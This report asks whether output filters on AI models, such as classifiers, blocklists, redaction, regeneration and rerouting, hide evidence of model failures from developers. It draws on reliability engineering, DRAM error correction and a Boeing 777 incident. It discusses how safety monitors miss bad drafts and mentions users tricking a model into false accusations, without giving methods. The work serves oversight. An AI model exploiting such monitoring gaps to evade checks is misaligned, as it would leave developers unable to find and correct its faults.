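# Do output filters hide evidence of model failures from AI developers?

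## Output filters, faults and failures

An output filter checks what an AI model has produced and blocks, edits, replaces or regenerates it before delivery. Companies add such filters to chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service programs because training does not reliably stop a model from producing dangerous instructions, false claims or private data. This report calls the model's original output the draft output, and what the user or the next program receives after filtering the delivered output. A good filter stops a bad draft from being delivered, but the draft is also evidence that something is wrong with the model, and that evidence is lost unless somebody keeps a record of it.

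Engineers who build reliable machines from unreliable parts faced this problem long before language models existed. Their terms for it (fault, error, failure and masking) also apply to a filtered model, with some adjustments.

### The main kinds of filter

*Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls that act while a model is running, places output filtering in a layer between the model and the end user. Software in that layer inspects the model's outputs, and optionally its inputs, and blocks or modifies whatever violates a documented policy. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, explains that input monitoring looks for attempts at misuse, while output monitoring catches unsafe responses before anyone reads them. When a filter blocks a request at the input, the model never writes a response, so nobody finds out what it would have written.

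Agents, which are models that act by calling tools such as an e-mail program, can be checked at more points. Microsoft lets customers of its Foundry platform put controls on the user's input, the agent's proposed tool calls, the tools' responses, and the final output. Only the controls on proposed tool calls and the final output are output filters, because the model doesn't produce the user's input or the tools' responses.

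Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a town councillor who hardly appears in the model's training data, and the model falsely writes that she went to prison for taking bribes. Several different kinds of mechanism could intercept that draft before it reaches the user.

A classifier, a second model trained to sort text into acceptable and unacceptable, can block the draft. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, runs a low-compute probe over the model's internal activations on all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Its classifiers can stop a response while it is still being sent to the user. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the stream then ends with the stop reason "refusal".

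A blocklist is a cruder filter that halts the program whenever a listed word or name appears. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke down over a handful of names, including David Mayer, Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI mishaps, links the breakdowns to hard-coded filters against harmful or defamatory content about particular people. Blocking the councillor's name would stop the invented claim that she was sentenced to prison, but it would also stop every true statement about her.

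Redaction removes only the offending part of an output. *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes a filter sold by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that replaces personal data with a label for its type, such as {NAME} for a name or {EMAIL} for an email address. If a model wrote that a named person went to prison for taking bribes, the user would see the same claim with {NAME} in place of the person's name.

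Rewriting goes further and repairs the text. In an example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, a model summarising a medical record writes "The patient name is Kevin", but the name in the record is Jane. The correction feature compares the summary with the record and changes the name to Jane. This needs a trustworthy source to compare against, which a hospital has but a chatbot answering questions about councillors may not. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes an assistant for questions about academic policy whose filter corrects minor violations in a draft and rejects major ones.

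In regeneration, the filter discards the draft and prompts the model for another. Guardrails AI, which makes software for checking model outputs, calls this "reask", and its program automatically prompts the model for an output that passes validation. The second or third draft about the councillor may leave out the prison sentence.

Rerouting sends the request to a different model. When a classifier blocks one of Anthropic's Fable models from answering a biology question, Opus 5 usually answers instead; for offensive cybersecurity, the substitute is Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

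Finally, a filter can block an agent's action by checking a proposed tool call, such as an e-mail about the councillor to the local newspaper. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents and their safeguards, intercepts each proposed call before execution and passes it, blocks it or returns corrective feedback. After feedback, for instance that a required parameter is missing, the agent revises its plan and retries, up to a set limit. Robots have similar safety layers, which *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) contrasts with the common language-model filter that scores a finished response and then blocks or rewrites it. A text filter does not necessarily cover actions. AWS warns that its personal-data filter does not check what a model writes into a tool call, so a customer's e-mail address can pass unmasked into a file.

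### Who "the developer" is

At least three parties might want to know about the councillor draft, and they do not see the same data.

The company that trains a model is the one that can change it. If it also runs the filter, it is best placed to see the prompt, the draft and the filter's decision together, as long as it keeps them. Anthropic required users of Claude Fable 5 to accept 30-day retention of prompts and outputs, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch.

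The company that builds a product on the model sees what the model's maker chooses to return. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* lists a risk category, a severity level and whether the filter acted. Anthropic returns a policy category, which can be empty. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* also describes what happens when a classifier stops a model midway and another model takes over. If the product is not streaming the text as it arrives, the response omits the first model's partial draft but still counts its tokens (the word fragments that models produce and companies bill for), so the company building the product can tell how long the draft was but cannot read it.

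The positions reverse when the builder runs its own filter. *Carolina Guide* describes logs of every filter event, but the assistant runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Unless someone shares those logs with OpenAI, it has only a record of a response that it delivered normally.

Outside evaluators who ran Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's coding tool in June 2026 sometimes got answers from the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts that the tool recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to work out which model they had tested. Data retention can also hinder outside evaluation. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to do its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have kept the secret questions.

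### From fault to failure

Reliability engineers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which are near-synonyms in everyday English. Two standard texts do so in nearly the same way. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. *Principles of Computer System Design* (Saltzer and Kaashoek, 2009) uses the example of a car tyre. A weak spot in the casing is a fault, even if it never causes trouble. If the casing cracks and the tyre blows out, sending the car off the road, the crash is a failure.

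In the councillor's case, the fault is a tendency, left by training, to fill gaps about real people with plausible misconduct. The fault is dormant while users ask for recipes. A question about an obscure politician activates it, and the model composes the accusation, which is the error. The model fails when it outputs the draft.

The product around the model has not failed yet. Both texts treat a component's failure as a fault in the larger system, which may still catch the result. Saltzer and Kaashoek return to their tyre example, in which a driver gets a flat but fits the spare and still arrives on time for an appointment. The chain ends if the filter stops the accusation, but if the filter misses it and the user reads it, the system has failed. If the user is another program, such as one that compiles background checks, the accusation enters that program as a fault and starts a new chain.

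The phrase "adjudged or hypothesized" suits language models because a tendency spread over billions of learned weights is much harder to inspect than a tyre casing. Developers mostly infer such a tendency from bad drafts, and without those drafts they have little evidence of it.

In this report, a latent fault is one that is present but unnoticed by those who could repair it. A fault can therefore be known to the company that builds the product and still be latent for the company that trained the model. Saltzer and Kaashoek instead call a fault latent when it "isn't affecting anything right now". Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant, and use "latent" for errors that are present but undetected. Neither usage quite fits a model that invents accusations every day behind a filter that catches them all, because the fault is active and the filter has detected the errors, yet the people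 who could retrain the model may know nothing about it.

### Four ways to contain an error

A component with an error inside it can do one of four things, according to Saltzer and Kaashoek. It can mask the error, so that the next level up does not realise anything went wrong. It can detect the error and report it at its interface. It can stop dead. Or it can do nothing and pass the bad result on. Taking the filtered model as the component and the user as the next level up, the filters fall out roughly like this:

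| Kind of filter | What the user receives | Way of containing the error |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking classifier | A refusal, often with a reason | Detect and report |
| Blocklist | An error message or a dead chat | Stop |
| Redaction | The draft with a placeholder in it | Partly mask, partly report |
| Rewriting | A corrected text | Mask |
| Regeneration | A later draft | Mask |
| Rerouting | Another model's answer | Mask, or report if the answer carries a label |
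| Blocked agent action | The result of the agent's next attempt, or a halt | Mask if the retry works, otherwise stop or report |
| Any filter that misses a bad draft | The bad draft | Do nothing |

Some of these placements are debatable. Strictly, masking means that the system's output stays correct although a component has failed. A refusal does not meet that standard, because the user wanted a biography and got none. A block replaces a harmful failure with a minor one. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. The placement of rerouting depends on whether it is labelled, which does not happen automatically. When OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* described the rerouting of some requests made to its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, only the latest alpha version of one client notified users about it, with the other clients due to follow within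 days.

Regeneration requires the most care. Engineers retry an operation to mask a transient fault, such as a cosmic ray that flips one bit in a memory chip. The second attempt works because the ray has passed, and there is nothing left to repair. A learned tendency that spoils one draft in five is what Saltzer and Kaashoek call an intermittent fault, because the defect is always present but only sometimes active. A retry will usually succeed against that too, so from the outside it looks identical to a transient fault, even though it needs repair.

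The table leaves out the developer because Saltzer and Kaashoek's scheme concerns what the next level up perceives, and the developer is not part of that level. A filter can therefore mask an error from the user while reporting it to a developer. With AWS's redaction, the user sees {NAME}, but the detection record returned to the builder's application contains the original value, which AWS says is "by design". Guardrails AI offers a setting that gives the user the bad text unchanged and logs the failed check. OpenAI advises companies whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to deny unauthorised tool calls and keep audit logs. Saltzer and Kaashoek say that a fault-tolerant component should always have some way to report that it masked an error, since persistent errors may otherwise accumulate unnoticed.

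Output filters are meant to hide bad drafts from users. When a filter stops a bad draft, someone who can repair the fault that produced it may or may not get enough information to do so. That depends on what the company has set the filter to record and who gets to read the record.

### Blocks without a model fault

Not every block reflects a model failure that someone should hear about, because some blocks are responses to attacks. Avižienis and colleagues define an attack as a malicious external fault. It normally needs a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the attack do harm. If a user tricks the model into accusing the councillor and the filter stops the draft, the draft still exposes a weakness in the model. If the filter stops the user's message before the model has written anything, the block is evidence of very little beyond what the user tried.

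Other blocks enforce a rule about access. Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, with safeguards added. A virology answer that the safeguards block may be accurate and exactly what the model's training was meant to produce. Similarly, OpenAI lets accounts that have lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex regain it by joining a programme for trusted users, which doesn't change the model's faults.

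Some blocks are mistakes by the filter. OpenAI told The Guardian, in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that one of its tools had wrongly flagged the name David Mayer. OpenAI fixed that block, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that several other names still caused an error. Anthropic warns builders that harmless work in cybersecurity, biology and machine learning can trigger its classifiers.

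False blocks can outnumber real ones because bad drafts are rare. An earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38 per cent of production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) lowers that rate to 0.05 per cent, or five exchanges in ten thousand. If one exchange in ten thousand contained a bad draft (an invented figure, but not an unreasonable one), at least four of every five blocks would be false. A developer who had only the number of blocks could not tell which one to investigate.

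## How filtering changes what developers can count

Once a filter is running, almost everything a developer can count, including the number of blocked outputs, reflects both the model's mistakes and the filter's. The developer can calculate the size of this effect from three rates.

### A million drafts

Let p be the bad-draft rate, the share of the model's drafts that are bad. Let r be filter recall, the share of those bad drafts that the filter stops. Let f be the false-block rate, the share of acceptable drafts that the filter stops as well. Every draft then falls into one of four groups:

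- bad and delivered: p(1 − r)
- bad and blocked: pr
- acceptable but blocked: (1 − p)f
- acceptable and delivered: (1 − p)(1 − f)

Of the three rates, only p describes how well the model behaves. A developer deciding whether the model needs repair wants to know p, but the size of each of the four groups depends on both p and a property of the filter.

Suppose a model writes a million drafts, 0.1 per cent of them are bad, and the filter catches 99 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the good ones. The first two percentages are invented, but the false-block rate is realistic, since *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes classifiers that Anthropic tuned to refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The table shows this starting point and three possible changes to it.

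| Situation | Bad outputs delivered | Bad drafts blocked | Acceptable drafts blocked | All blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 990 | 999 | 1,989 |
| Model worsens (p triples to 0.3%) | 30 | 2,970 | 997 | 3,967 |
| Filter misses more (r falls to 97%) | 30 | 970 | 999 | 1,969 |
| Filter blocks more acceptable drafts (f doubles to 0.2%) | 10 | 990 | 1,998 | 2,988 |

The number of bad outputs reaching users rises from 10 to 30 if the model produces bad outputs three times as often, or if the model stays the same and the filter's recall drops by two percentage points. A developer who sees only delivered outputs can't tell whether the model or the filter needs work.

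The block count helps somewhat. When the model worsens and bad drafts triple, the count only roughly doubles, because it includes about a thousand false blocks, and that number hardly changes. When the filter's recall slips, the count falls by 20. Nobody would notice that drop, because chance alone would shift a count of that size by about 45 from one million drafts to the next.

A rise in false blocks is the most misleading change because it brings the total to 2,988, close to the 2,978 that would result if the bad-draft rate doubled instead.

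False-block rates do change in practice. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors that look for agents an attacker has taken over. With attacks at 2 per cent of traffic, 11.7 per cent of one detector's alerts were correct when the harmless traffic was ordinary, and 3.9 per cent were correct when all of the harmless traffic was hard to tell from an attack. That drop means about three times as many false alerts for every true one. A filter could therefore block more drafts because users start asking trickier but legitimate questions, even if the model behaves as well as before.

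Updates to the checking software can do the same. MagicSchool, which sells AI tools to schools, uses language models as judges to grade samples of its products' outputs. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that a vendor's upgrade to one judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97 per cent to 11 per cent in one day. The outputs had not got worse, but the team had to spend real time investigating to establish that.

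The share of blocks that are correct is pr/[pr + (1 − p)f], or about half in the example. Some published detectors do worse. *HALLMARK* (2026) applies the same formula to tools that look for invented citations. If 2 per cent of citations are invented, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are real citations flagged by mistake. At the example's bad-draft rate of 0.1 per cent, only 0.4 per cent of alerts from the hijacking detector described above would be correct.

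### Reviewing what users received

A company might try to measure its model by having people read a random sample of conversations, but this works badly if it has kept only the delivered outputs. At the starting rate, a review of 10,000 delivered outputs would turn up 0.1 bad ones on average, so about nine reviews in ten would find none. After the model had become three times worse, about three reviews in four would still find none. Reviewers would have to read roughly 300,000 delivered outputs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one bad output at the starting rate.

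Ten thousand unfiltered drafts would contain about 10 bad ones at the start and 30 after the model worsened. The filter makes the same amount of reading about a hundred times less informative because it removes most of the bad drafts, which is also why it is useful to users.

### When the filter asks for another draft

Regeneration needs a formula of its own, because a blocked draft leads to another draft and not to a refusal. Write b for the share of drafts the filter blocks, pr + (1 − p)f, and assume that each new draft is as likely to be bad as the one before. The first draft is bad and gets through with probability p(1 − r). The second does so with probability b times that, the third with b² times that, and so on. The series adds up to p(1 − r)/(1 − b). Since 1 − b is the share of drafts that pass, the rate of bad deliveries is

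p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With the starting figures, this is about 10 in a million, almost the same as with blocking, but without the 1,989 refusals. That is a clear improvement for users.

However, the average does not show what happens on the prompts where the model does worst. If a prompt produces a bad draft 90 per cent of the time, a blocking filter would deliver a bad answer to 0.9 per cent of the people who send it. With unlimited retries, the figure is 8.3 per cent, because the filter checks about nine drafts on average before one passes, and it could miss any of the bad ones. If every draft were bad, unlimited retries would always end in a bad answer.

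The number of retries is therefore valuable evidence, which the delivered text doesn't show. In the example, a typical prompt needs 1.002 drafts on average and the troublesome one needs about nine, so a developer could find the troublesome prompt from the retry count alone.

### What each kind of filter removes

Blocking and regeneration both discard the draft. If the filter stops a response partway through, the model never writes the rest, and nobody can tell whether it was about to give dangerous detail or add a warning and stop. A blocklist leaves even less evidence, because the developer may learn that the word "Mayer" halted a conversation but not what the model was going to say about him.

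Redaction keeps the sentence but removes the part that would identify the fault. Reciting a real person's e-mail address from training data is a different fault from making up a plausible one, but the filter replaces both with {EMAIL}. A successful rewrite leaves no sign of a fault at all. If the filter corrects "Kevin" to "Jane" in a medical summary, the result is identical to a summary that was right the first time, so anyone scoring delivered summaries will count both as correct.

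Blocked agent actions are similar. If a filter stops an agent from e-mailing a newspaper about the councillor and the agent then finishes its task properly, a test that looks only at the final result will record a success.

Even a stored draft may be of little use without its context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that some outputs look harmless on their own and cannot be interpreted without the prompt that led to them, so Anthropic moved to classifiers that judge the response together with the prompt. A reviewer who received only those drafts would mark correct blocks as mistakes. How much context a reviewer needs depends on the failure. Many of MagicSchool's judges look only at a single output, which is enough to spot an answer that breaks off halfway.

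Finally, developers lose information about why a response was blocked, including which component blocked it. A refusal that the model wrote itself is usually a success of its training, while one that an output filter substituted for a bad draft means the training failed. The two can look alike to the user, and a developer who counts refusals adds them together.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured how far a total count of refusals can mislead. They studied guards that check the prompt before the model answers, which are not output filters, but the counting problem is the same. They kept the guard, the models and the set of requests the same and changed only what the guard read. The guard produced 0 per cent of the system's refusals in one setting, 41 to 45 per cent in another and 99 per cent in a third, and the model produced the rest. All three settings would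 have looked identical in an ordinary results table. Whoever runs the guard can easily separate the two sources, because the guard inserts the same sentence each time it blocks a request.

### Evidence from memory chips

Researchers have measured what happens when computer memory corrects its own errors without reporting them. DRAM, the main memory in computers and phones, stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away and must be refreshed many times a second. As manufacturers shrank the cells that hold these charges, single-bit errors became more common, and manufacturers began building error-correcting codes into the chips, which engineers call on-die error correction. The chip stores a few check bits with each block of data and uses them to find and flip a wrong bit. It doesn't report its corrections, and manufacturers keep the design secret, partly because it could reveal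 how many faulty cells they produce.

Patel, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Modeling On-Die Error Correction in Modern DRAM*, tested 232 chips with built-in error correction and 82 chips of the previous generation without it. They caused errors by delaying the refresh, which lets more charge leak from the memory cells. The newer chips showed far fewer errors, but that alone could not establish whether the cells had improved or the correction was hiding their faults. A developer comparing two filtered models faces the same ambiguity.

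To resolve this, the team built a statistical method that works backwards from the visible errors. It simulates many possible codes and raw error rates and picks the combination that best explains the chip's behavior. The best match was a code that adds 8 check bits to every 128 bits of data and can correct one error among them. The inferred raw error rates were also lower than those of the older chips, so the cells themselves were better under these test conditions.

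Correction also distorted the pattern of errors. In an uncorrected chip, errors from leaking charge rise exponentially with temperature, and engineers rely on this to predict behaviour at temperatures they can't test. Patel's team could measure between 55 and 70 °C, where the visible errors still seemed to follow an exponential curve. Their simulations indicated that the visible rate departs from the curve above and below that range, so an engineer who extended the curve would get the wrong rate. Correction can also add errors, because a code that can fix one error may respond to two by flipping a correct bit. In one harsh test, with five minutes between refreshes at 70 °C, the visible error rate was 4.16 per cent, against an inferred raw rate of 3.83 per cent.

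A year later, in *Bit-Exact ECC Recovery (BEER)*, Patel, Kim and colleagues simulated three codes of the same type on the same kind of random raw errors, and each produced a different pattern of visible errors. Two chips with identical cells can therefore show a customer different error patterns. The team then worked out the exact codes in 80 real chips from three manufacturers. They wrote data patterns in which only chosen bits could lose their charge, and delayed the refresh until there were more errors than the code could correct. If any other bit flipped, the correction must have flipped it by mistake. With enough of these mistakes, a computer could solve for the code, taking a median of 57 hours for codes of realistic length. The manufacturers would not confirm the answers, so the team tested the method on 115,300 simulated codes, and it recovered all of them.

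The third study in the series, *HARP* (Patel, Oliveira and Mutlu, 2021), examines how to find weak bits, those liable to fail, so that the rest of the machine can work around them. It shows that error correction can turn n weak bits into as many as 2ⁿ − 1 bits that fail visibly, so eight weak bits can produce up to 255. These visible failures are also harder to provoke, because each occurs only when a particular combination of weak bits fails at once. Testers can't observe which combinations have already occurred, so a bit may still be at risk however many tests it has passed.

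The proposed remedy is to let testers read the data without correction. In simulations where each weak bit failed half the time, a tester with this access needed 20.6 per cent as many test rounds as the best existing method when a block had two weak bits, and 62.1 per cent as many when it had five.

Patel's doctoral thesis, *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022), brings this work together and concludes that outsiders can recover the information that error correction obscures. *A Case for Transparent Reliability in DRAM Systems* (2022) points out that a system designer must either spend time and resources on reverse engineering or find a trustworthy source for that information.

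Information about hidden errors would be harder to recover from a language model than from a memory chip. The methods used for memory chips rely on well-established facts about raw errors, such as their random distribution across the chip, and on the ability to deliberately cause more errors than the correction can fix. Nobody has a comparable law for a language model's bad drafts, which cluster by topic, language and phrasing.

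Filters also miss some kinds of failure more often than others. Suppose a model writes 900 invented accusations and 100 wrong dates, and its filter stops 99.9 per cent of the accusations but only half of the dates. Users receive about one accusation and 50 wrong dates. A developer working from delivered outputs would start with the dates, although the model invents accusations nine times as often. Unlike the buyer of a memory chip, the company that runs the filter can keep the unfiltered drafts, so it doesn't have to infer the model's failures from what users receive.

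### The filter as a sensor

There is a good argument that the filter creates most of the evidence, rather than taking it away as assumed so far. No company can have people read a million drafts, but a filter checks every one, and the company could keep a record of each block. In the example, one in a thousand randomly chosen drafts is bad, compared with one in two drafts in the block log.

Memory again provides the precedent, because error correction helps people find faults when the memory controller does it and reports the results, although it hides them when it happens silently inside the chip. In many servers, the controller, which is outside the chips, corrects errors and reports them. Without error correction, the system does not detect that a memory error has occurred, according to the data-storage blog StorageMojo. Schroeder and Pinheiro (2009), in *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, studied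 memory errors across a large fleet of servers over two and a half years, and Meza, Wu and colleagues, in *Revisiting Memory Errors in Large-Scale Production Data Centers*, studied them in every server at Facebook. *HARP* also uses correction to find faults. Once the tester has found the weak bits that show up in the raw data, a second code in the controller corrects any remaining failure the first time it appears and records its location for repair.

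Whether a filter leaves a developer better or worse informed than having no filter therefore depends mostly on whether it records what it blocks. Suppose that one in a hundred users who receive a bad output complains about it. This figure is also invented, and it is probably too high for the councillor example, since most readers wouldn't know that the accusation was false. With no filter, the million drafts produce 1,000 bad deliveries and 10 complaints. With a filter that keeps no records, they produce 10 bad deliveries and, most of the time, no complaints. With a filter that stores what it blocks, the developer has 990 bad drafts to study.

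Developers can also use the log to distinguish changes that look alike in the totals. If reviewers read 100 blocked drafts at random, they should find about 50 bad ones at the starting point and about 75 after the model has become three times worse. If false blocks doubled instead, they would find about 33. But the log is nearly useless for noticing a fall in recall, after which they would find 49, because it does not include the drafts that the filter missed. Estimating the number of missed drafts takes a separate measurement.

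People also have to trust the blocks enough to keep reading them, and MagicSchool's experience is discouraging at first. Its judges don't block anything, but they flag bad outputs, as a filter would, so that staff can change the product. Over six months they made 2.5 million evaluations and reported 140,000 failures. The company had a second model re-examine all the reported failures, and it did not confirm 94 per cent of them.

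The team then made the judges stricter about what counted as a failure. Most judges now had to fail an output several times in a row, up to five, before it reached the main queue, and many of the written instructions limited failures to clear and serious cases. On test cases, the old arrangement had produced 4,002 flags, 24 of them real, while the new one produced 88, 43 of them real. The new judges also caught all 570 deliberately egregious failures, but Rohlfs and colleagues wrote those cases to be unambiguous, so the result is weak evidence of how well the judges catch subtler ones.

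A filter can't simply copy this, because its two jobs need different thresholds. To protect users, it should block drafts that are merely doubtful, but reviewers' time is better spent on drafts that are clearly bad. Developers should probably block drafts at one level of suspicion and send them to reviewers at a higher one. MagicSchool does something close to this when its judges disagree, recording the case at lower priority, outside the main queue.

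Even a precise filter with a complete log covers only the failures it was built to detect. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so even a perfect log from them would contain nothing about the councillor.

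## How unreported failures accumulate

A developer who keeps no record of blocked drafts loses track of how often the model fails. In hardware, not knowing about failures becomes more dangerous over time, because each masked failure leaves one fewer spare part. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking conceals "a possibly progressive and eventually fatal loss of protective redundancy", where redundancy means the extra parts or information that let a system survive a failure. They write that practical designs therefore generally combine masking with error detection.

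Saltzer and Kaashoek describe a badly made memory chip with one bit stuck at zero. Whenever a program stores a one there, the error-correcting code restores it, and the computer works normally. Then a cosmic ray flips a second bit. The code can correct only one error at a time, so the memory returns wrong data. An engineer who later tests the chip by writing new data and reading it back will probably find nothing wrong, because the ray has passed and the code is again correcting the stuck bit. If the memory had reported its first correction, someone could have replaced the chip before the ray struck.

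### Three engines and a mechanic

Saltzer and Kaashoek use an imaginary aeroplane to show how much repair is worth. It has three engines and needs two to stay in the air. Each engine runs for an average of 6,000 hours before it fails. The engines fail independently, and their failures are memoryless, so an old engine is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one.

With three engines running, each hour of flight adds three hours of engine time. The plane therefore accumulates 6,000 engine-hours, enough for one failure on average, in 2,000 hours of flight. The two remaining engines take another 3,000 hours to accumulate 6,000 more, so the plane is down to one engine after 5,000 hours on average. A plane that has only one engine, and needs only one, would last 6,000 hours on average.

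The extra engines do help on a short trip. A single engine fails on about one six-hour flight in a thousand, while the three-engine plane loses two engines on about three flights in a million. But that figure assumes all three engines work at take-off. If one has already failed and nobody has noticed, the plane fails on about two flights in a thousand, which is worse than with a single engine.

Now suppose that a mechanic can walk out along the wing and replace a failed engine in an hour. A first failure still happens every 2,000 hours. During the hour of repair, each of the other two engines has a 1 in 6,000 chance of failing, so the chance that either does is about 1 in 3,000. On average the plane will get through about 3,000 first failures, 2,000 hours apart, before a second one catches the mechanic at work. That makes 6 million hours. Writing MTTF for one engine's mean time to failure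 and MTTR for the mean time to repair, the calculation is

MTTF/3 × MTTF/(2·MTTR) = MTTF²/(6·MTTR)

The repair time in this formula starts at the moment of failure, so it includes any time before somebody notices the failure. The formula is an approximation that works when repairs are quick. Adding the 5,000 hours from the case without repair makes it exact under the same assumptions. The table shows what happens as the delay grows.

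| Average time from failure to repair | Average time until two engines are out |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6,005,000 hours |
| 100 hours | 65,000 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 11,000 hours |
| No repair | 5,000 hours |

For data copied onto three disks, each with a five-year life and a ten-hour replacement time, Saltzer and Kaashoek's formula gives a mean time to failure of 3,650 years, but they list several reasons not to believe it. The disks may come from the same batch and share a defect, or be in the same room when an earthquake hits, so their failures are not independent. Old disks fail more often than middle-aged ones, so failures are not memoryless either. The person doing the repair may also pull out the wrong disk. Because the formula contains a square, it magnifies mistakes in the designer's estimates. If parts fail 20 times as often as expected and repair times stay the same, the system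 fails 400 times as often. A designer who doesn't count masked errors can't discover the higher failure rate in time.

### The Boeing 777 upset of 1 August 2005

An aircraft incident near Perth, Western Australia, shows how a real machine can lose its backup parts over several years. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traces it to the air data inertial reference unit, which supplies the flight computers with the aircraft's speed, attitude and acceleration. The unit contained six accelerometers, six gyroscopes and four processors, and it could keep working after a failure in any of these groups. Airlines could therefore put off repairs, which saved money and kept aircraft on schedule.

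Laboratory tests after the incident dated four failures inside the unit.

| Date | Part that failed | Resulting message |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2001 | Accelerometer 5 | A maintenance message about an internal failure |
| 16 November 2004 | Processor 2 | Nothing beyond the same message |
| 30 May 2005 | Gyroscope 1 | Nothing beyond the same message |
| 1 August 2005 | Accelerometer 6 | A status message in the cockpit and a second maintenance message |

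Most broken accelerometers read zero, but number 5 failed with a high reading. The unit stopped using it, as intended, and recorded the failure in memory. However, the software did not check that memory when the unit restarted, which happened after every shutdown of the aircraft's electrical system. When accelerometer 6 failed four years later, the software correctly excluded it but began using number 5 again at the same moment.

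About a second later, the aircraft pitched up to 18 degrees while climbing on autopilot through roughly 36,500 feet on its way to Kuala Lumpur. It rose to about 41,000 feet while its speed fell from 270 to 158 knots, and the displays warned the pilots that they were close to both the maximum speed and a stall. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pushed the nose down. The automatic throttle then added thrust, because the crew had left its arming switches on. Each time the pilots tried the autopilot again, the aircraft pitched or banked, so they flew back to Perth by hand and landed safely.

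The software error was in every version of the program from the start, but in version 03 other functions suppressed its effect. The manufacturer revised those functions in version 04, released in December 1998, to make the units easier to repair in the workshop, and this exposed the error. Nobody had known about it, because none of the certification tests combined a high-reading accelerometer, a restart and a second failure.

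The primary flight computer also reduced the first upward pitch by comparing the unit's accelerations with those from a separate backup unit and using a middle value. Boeing had concluded during development that the bad outputs this feature guarded against could not occur, but kept the feature anyway.

Johnson and Holloway argue in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* that masking kept the crew and the maintenance teams from understanding the state of the aircraft. Boeing supplied a checklist for unreliable airspeed for its other aircraft types, but these pilots had none because the unit's design was supposed to make one unnecessary. Johnson and Holloway credit masking with sparing crews extra work and mechanics the rush of unscheduled repairs, but they fear that staff "may not recognize the gradual erosion of the safety mechanisms".

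Lack of visibility explains only part of what went wrong, because anyone with a maintenance terminal could read a maintenance message on the ground. The airline's paperwork records the message from 31 May 2005 until the upset, so mechanics could have seen it for at least two months. But an airline had to replace the unit only after a status message appeared in the cockpit, and then had three days to do so. Boeing told the ATSB that airlines decided whether to act on the maintenance message alone "on an economic basis, not a safety basis". The maintenance message also stayed the same after one, two and three failures, so mechanics couldn't tell from it that the margin was shrinking.

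If the airline had replaced the unit at any time in those four years, the software could not have started using the broken accelerometer again. The airline therefore needed a rule that required action, as well as a more informative message. Four weeks after the upset, it introduced something close to such a rule by telling its pilots to check for accelerometer faults before every departure and to take specific precautions if they found one.

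This one serious incident does not prove that putting off such repairs is usually dangerous. The manufacturer found four other units of the same type in which two accelerometers had failed, and none had produced false readings. The policy had worked each time because the broken parts happened to fail in a harmless way.

### Camouflage and decay

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described a similar danger in factories two decades earlier. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for its effects, so that operators see no trend until it is beyond control. If a tank springs a leak, a controller can keep the level steady by opening the inlet valve further. The operator sees a normal level until the valve is fully open and the tank starts to empty. Bainbridge recommends that the automatic system watch for unusual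 movements as well as correct them, and that it fail obviously. In a filter that regenerates bad drafts, the number of retries corresponds to the valve position.

Bainbridge also doubts that people will notice much by watching, since even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Developers could easily record blocked outputs without noticing what they are, too, if the log gives nobody a reason to act.

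Jens Rasmussen studied industrial accidents at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he concludes that when several defences protect a system, they are likely to degenerate systematically over time. Breaching one of them has no visible effect, so people under pressure to cut costs get no signal that they have gone too far. One of his examples is the capsizing of a car ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for loads, passenger numbers, crew schedules and docking had each been trying to work efficiently, and none of them could see how much the others had already reduced the safety margin.

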